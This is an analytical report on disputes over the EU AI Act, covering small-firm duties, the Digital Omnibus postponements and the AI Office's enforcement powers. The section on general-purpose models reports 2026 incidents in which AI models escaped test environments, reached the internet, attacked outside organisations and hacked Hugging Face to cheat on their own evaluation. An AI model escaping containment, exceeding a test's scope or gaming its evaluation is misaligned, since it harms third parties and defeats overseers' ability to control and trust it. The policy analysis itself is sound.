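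Mazzini repeated and sharpened the points he had made about small companies while he was an official. The Act offers them lower assessment fees, simpler forms and the sandboxes, but no exemption based on turnover. Orssich had refused to exempt them because they can build harmful systems. Mazzini admitted that they can, but still wanted duties that grow with the company. He also wondered whether regulators would have the capacity to make the sandboxes useful. That is still hard to judge, because the EU has since moved the date for national sandboxes to August 2027, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

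Mazzini did change his mind about the horizontal approach. He said in the second part of Spence's write-up that if he were advising on AI policy now, he would start sector by sector. In his view, one law for every industry had been hard to write precisely and was bound to become too broad. The EU could have begun with a few clear high-risk uses and built up enforcement step by step. A year earlier, he had seen no reason to treat schools and workplaces differently. He added that rules for separate sectors would need strong coordination, the difficulty that a single law was supposed to avoid.

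He blamed much of the complexity on the negotiations. He said some policymakers struggled to tell automation from intelligence, and others concentrated on extreme, hypothetical risks. Parliament and the Council each arrived with its own internal compromises and kept adding to the text. He recalled that the possibility of companies leaving Europe had come up only in passing. The dominant idea, which Sioli still defends, was that trust leads to adoption. Mazzini called it a "compelling theory" that might prove true, but doubted whether the obligations were in proportion to it.

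### The NZZ interview and the replies to it

Mazzini expressed his strongest doubts about the AI Act in an interview published by the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (NZZ) on 12 September 2025. The English quotations come from *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an essay on Silicon Continent, a blog about Europe's economy. NZZ publishes in German, so the quotations are presumably translations and may not capture his exact meaning.

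Mazzini said ChatGPT's arrival had created "enormous time pressure" and fed "apocalyptic scenarios". The essay mentions the open letter calling for a pause and a 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, warned about extinction. The legislators attached a new section to a nearly finished text instead of carefully preparing a separate law. The terms of Parliament and the Commission were due to end in 2024, and "everyone was keen to pass a law fast".

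He now wanted the EU to stop the law and undo the parts that already applied, or else change it substantially. "I now have doubts about whether AI technology should be regulated at all," he said. He thought it would have been better to close specific gaps in existing law.

In the spring he had told Spence, "I still believe in the value of regulating AI." The two statements, made five months apart, are compatible, because someone who wants to close specific legal gaps still wants some rules for AI. He had most likely given up on a law about the technology as such, and moving from sector rules to filling gaps is a fairly small change. His complaint about alarm was not new, since he had dismissed the extinction scenarios while still in office.

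The essay in Silicon Continent agrees with Mazzini that the Act is harmful but argues that the release of ChatGPT does not explain most of its faults, because the high-risk categories predate the rush to regulate general-purpose models. Its example is teaching software that works out what each child has not yet understood and adapts the lessons. The Act treats this software as high-risk, and an American entrepreneur who was building such a product told the essay's writer that he would stay out of Europe. The essay also says that the Act's many supervisory bodies predate the rush, which is less accurate. The proposal did include a board of member states and a system of national authorities, but the AI Office and the scientific panel came later.

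The reply is strong because the high-risk rules come from the proposal that Mazzini designed. When he blames the panic after ChatGPT, he is mostly criticising other people's work, and he has been gentler about his own. He told Spence that the requirements for high-risk systems had mostly followed the best thinking of the time, and he left open whether they were specific enough or too heavy a burden.

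Fredrik Erixon, of the Brussels think tank ECIPE, raised a similar objection in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?* He found serious faults in the Act's basic legal concepts and in the attempt to protect many kinds of rights through a law about one fast-changing technology. He did not accept that the problem was "all about" the general-purpose rules, and he thought a pause would only delay the faults he had found. He wanted the EU to review all the laws that affect AI together, including the GDPR and the Data Act, because companies feel their combined effect.

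The objection is a fair account of the NZZ interview but does not fit Mazzini's wider record, since he had criticised the breadth of the whole law in the spring. Erixon also recalled that in the early discussions Mazzini tried to draw attention to how the AI Act would interact with other laws, which the analyses behind the proposal barely covered. Erixon is a critic of the law, but his recollection agrees with what Mazzini said publicly in 2024 and suggests that at least one of Mazzini's doubts dates from the drafting.

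No statement by Mazzini from 2026 has been found, so it is unknown whether the postponement of the high-risk rules that year addressed any of his objections.

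## Where Mazzini and his former colleagues disagree, and what the evidence shows

### Whether the Act holds back European AI

Sioli blames Europe's weak position in AI on fragmented markets, and says the Act leaves about 90% of the AI market alone. Mazzini fears that the Act's cost and uncertainty make that position worse, above all for smaller companies.

Sioli's 90 percent figure is the midpoint of the Commission's own forecast. The 2021 impact assessment, published with the proposal, expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to be high-risk, which leaves 85 to 95 percent outside the main rules. She may have been repeating that forecast, which dates from before anyone had tried to classify real systems under the law.

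In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%. The high-risk share in this sample was therefore between 18% and 58%, and even 18% is above the Commission's range. But the sample was not random, and the institute worked from a draft of the Act. The final version has an exception for systems in sensitive fields that pose no significant risk, so the share under it is probably lower. The 40% is stronger evidence for Mazzini's concern than the 18%, because he worried about companies that cannot tell which rules apply to them.

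Sioli's word "unregulated" was also too strong, because every company that supplied or used AI at the time had to make sure its staff understood the technology well enough. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) softened this duty, partly because of the burden on smaller firms. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level.

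The Commission was more careful in its written answer E-002203/2024 to the European Parliament. Virkkunen (2025), in *Parliamentary question*, gave no percentage and claimed only that the "vast majority" of systems escape the main obligations. She added that more than 150 advice centres, the European Digital Innovation Hubs, had delivered over 20,000 services to small and medium-sized firms. These figures measure the help on offer, not what the AI Act costs a company, and the hubs advise on digital technology in general.

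In 2025 the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned a study that covers the companies' side, *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) conducted 15 interviews for it in September and October and held a workshop with 15 stakeholders. The participants came from civil society groups and from companies of all sizes, in fields such as banking, healthcare and car manufacturing.

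Companies generally supported the Act's aims and its division of systems by risk. Some participants welcomed a single EU law in place of national ones, as Sioli would expect. But companies struggled to tell whether a system was high-risk, and who was responsible when one firm built on another's model. Hacker and colleagues list consequences including longer development times, sceptical investors, firms that avoid high-risk products altogether, and "calculated non-compliance". Civil society groups warned that simplification must not weaken people's rights, especially against biometric surveillance.

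The study shows how the Act could slow companies down, but its 15 interviews can't be used to estimate what share of European firms has these problems, because the researchers chose participants for variety. The German AI Association, an industry group, supported the work and gave the researchers access to its networks. Robert Kilian of CertifAI, who had spoken at the Bundestag hearing, is one of the three authors and has a commercial interest in how the rules turn out. The most important limitation is that the high-risk rules did not yet apply, so participants could describe their preparations and fears but not what compliance had cost them.

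Outside figures also support Sioli's explanation. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that barriers between European countries were equivalent to a tariff of about 44% on manufactured goods and 110% on services. Economists infer such figures from how little countries trade with each other, so the estimates include the effects of differences in language and taste as well as law. Even much lower barriers would seriously handicap a young software company, and Europe's barriers are far older than the AI Act.

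Fragmentation is therefore very probably the larger cause of the existing gap, though the Act may be adding to it in the fields it covers most heavily. Comparing investment and product launches in those fields with those in other kinds of AI, before and after the high-risk rules apply, would help settle the matter, and Britain and Switzerland could serve as a check. The EU's database of high-risk systems will also make the 90 percent figure easier to test, because companies must also register systems they consider exempt under the no-significant-risk exception.

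### Whether to exempt small firms

Mazzini wanted duties that grow with the company, and thought the EU could have exempted firms from some rules until they reached a certain size. Orssich rejected an exemption because a small company can build a system as harmful as a large company's.

The original Act already gave small firms more than sandboxes and lower assessment fees. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on AI systems is a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million that breaks the high-risk rules therefore risks at most €60,000, or 3% of its turnover, rather than €15 million. Companies with fewer than ten employees could also use a simplified quality management system.

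The Digital Omnibus on AI extended the simplified system to all small and medium-sized firms, which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees. It also created a category for "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown that definition but have fewer than 750 employees. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide with the same name as the law, small mid-caps now get the lower maximum fine as well. For a mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum for a high-risk breach falls from €15 million to €3 million. Small firms and mid-caps will also have priority in any sandbox that the AI Office sets up.

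This partly addresses Mazzini's complaint. Parliament and the Council accepted that a growing company should not suddenly face all the rules for large ones, which is close to his idea. But they did not exempt any firm because of its size or turnover. A two-person company that sells software for sorting job applications still has to meet the high-risk requirements, even if its paperwork is simpler and fines are smaller.

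Orssich has the better argument about full exemption. The size of a supplier is a poor guide to how many people its product affects, since a tiny company can sell hiring software to an employer with 100,000 applicants. Mazzini has a point about cost, because a large company can spread the price of documentation and legal advice over more sales. An exemption based on how many people a system affects would address both arguments, though regulators would find that number harder to check than turnover.

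The relief on fines does little for an honest start-up that is struggling with its documentation, because fines matter only to companies that break the rules. Until the high-risk rules apply, there can be no data on what compliance costs small and large suppliers per product, or on which suppliers' systems cause harm.

### Whether general-purpose models needed their own rules

Sioli's office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and she has defended the accompanying Code of Practice. Mazzini thinks legislators were rushed and alarmed when they added these rules to a nearly finished law.

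Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from the providers of these models, get access to the models for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). As a last resort, it can restrict a model on the European market or order its recall.

AI agents had escaped from tests before these powers began. In May 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the AI Act required OpenAI to report this and that the company did not. In July, two OpenAI models used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to cheat on their own evaluation, according to Stan (2026)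 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

Companies other than OpenAI had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, Google announced that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test.

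The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. It asked how companies protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. Providers of the most capable models got additional questions. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and interprets the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to be ready. He is well placed to know because his firm represents model providers, but such firms also benefit when their clients take enforcement seriously.

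In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic separate requests about the escapes, and later asked for more information. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

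On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

One reading of these events is that the rules proved necessary. Mazzini said in 2024 that the drafters had never considered the risk of a system getting out of control, and two years later systems from three companies did get out of control. His doubts were about human extinction, which is very different from a hacked company. But the incidents were the kind of concrete harm he had wanted the law to address, and a law that covered only the intended uses of finished products would not have applied to them. Criminal law is a poor substitute, since hacking offences usually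 require intent and nobody at these companies seems to have intended an attack.

The other reading is that the rules have been hard to enforce. The duties for the most capable models had applied for almost a year before the July attack and did not prevent it. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to report serious incidents and reassess their risks. OpenAI's failure to report in May suggests that the Commission cannot rely on companies to come forward.

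It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October. The Act exempts research, and much of the law applies only when a company places a product on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply before a model is released. The Commission says the duties cover a model's whole life, from the start of its large training run until its retirement. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

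The Commission's interpretation fits the law's purpose better, because a duty to prevent loss of control does little good if it begins only after the dangerous tests. It is much less certain that the EU's courts would accept it. The gap in the law also somewhat supports Mazzini's complaint about haste. More careful legislators might have stated plainly whether the rules cover an unreleased model that does damage outside the laboratory.

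Enforcement requires enough staff, even when the legal power is clear. Stan counted 36 people in the unit responsible for evaluating the most advanced models, slightly fewer than Virkkunen had told Parliament. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even with the posts planned for 2027, the safety and regulation units together would have only about 110 people, some of whom work on other parts of the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise, but the new posts are contract positions.

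A small office has to trust much of what companies tell it. In November, Pour Demain and two other organisations, along with two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to let the office verify companies' claims, for example about how much computing power they use. A false figure could keep a model below the threshold for the stricter duties. The office has some help from a panel of 60 independent experts and from an online tool that lets company employees report violations confidentially, according to the European Commission.

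Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that another difficulty is that a provider facing a restriction on one model can say it has shut that model down and moved to another. He suggested that the office make clear what it could require to prevent the next incident, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the provider has solved the safety problem.

So far, there is a stronger case for having such rules than for believing that these particular ones work. A formal decision against OpenAI or Anthropic that survives in court would do most to change that, because it would establish whether the Act covers models in testing. If companies began to report their next incidents without being asked, that would also suggest the rules are working.

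### Whether to halt, delay or keep the law

Mazzini wanted the EU to stop the Act and undo the parts that already applied, or to change it substantially. Sioli defended the law but left open the possibility of postponing the high-risk rules if the technical standards were not ready.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. In its version, the length of the delay to the high-risk rules depended on progress on standards and other preparations, up to a latest possible date. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

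| What changed | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for standalone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for countries to set up sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

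Parliament and the Council gave practical reasons for the delay. The standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing products were all late. As a result, the burden on companies was "heavier than expected", and keeping the old date risked a large rise in costs. The Council's press release of 29 June also presented the law as a step towards a more competitive Europe.

Under the new ban, suppliers may not sell a system intended to make sexual deepfakes or child abuse material. They also may not sell one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such images unless they have taken reasonable precautions, such as filtering its output. The ban also covers anyone who deliberately uses an ordinary image generator to make them. Legislators attached the Act's highest fines to this new ban, so they are unlikely to have given up on regulating AI.

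Other changes moved the law towards Mazzini's position, although no evidence shows that he influenced them. The AI Act mostly no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead write AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. Mazzini recommended this sector-by-sector approach in 2025, and Hacker and colleagues had also proposed more sectoral rules. For products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the Commission can remove particular AI Act duties where the product's own law already gives equal protection.

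The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI inside a product is high-risk. Software that only makes a machine faster or more convenient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people or property. More companies may now use sensitive data, such as data on race, to find and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. Mazzini had complained that the Act made such work difficult. The Omnibus kept the bans on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which he had also criticised.

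Erixon objected that a pause would only delay the faults he saw in the Act, and his objection applies to much of the Omnibus. The Omnibus keeps the list of high-risk uses in fields such as education and employment but gives companies 16 more months to comply. Even then, they may not have the guidance they need. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the standalone rules begin, to explain how suppliers should monitor high-risk systems after sale. If the standards are late again, the fixed dates will still apply unless legislators pass another postponement.

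For some products, the delay could last much longer than 16 months. If a company has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A developer therefore has a reason to launch hiring software in November 2027 instead of January 2028. Software that needs frequent major updates will soon lose this exemption, but a stable product could keep it for years.

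The AI Office now also supervises AI systems whose supplier belongs to the same corporate group as the maker of the underlying model, except in areas such as law enforcement and finance. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it can impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. After about 220 days at the full rate, these penalties would exceed 3% of annual turnover, the usual maximum fine.

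Overall, the outcome is closer to what Sioli was prepared to accept than to what Mazzini asked for. The high-risk rules were postponed, but the general-purpose rules began on time and the law kept its horizontal structure except for machinery. Mazzini can fairly point out that legislators have acknowledged the burden he warned about and turned to sectoral law to reduce it. The next test is 2 December 2027. If the standards and national authorities are ready and the rules take effect, Sioli will have been right that the dispute was mainly about timing. A second postponement would suggest that the problem lies in the law's design.
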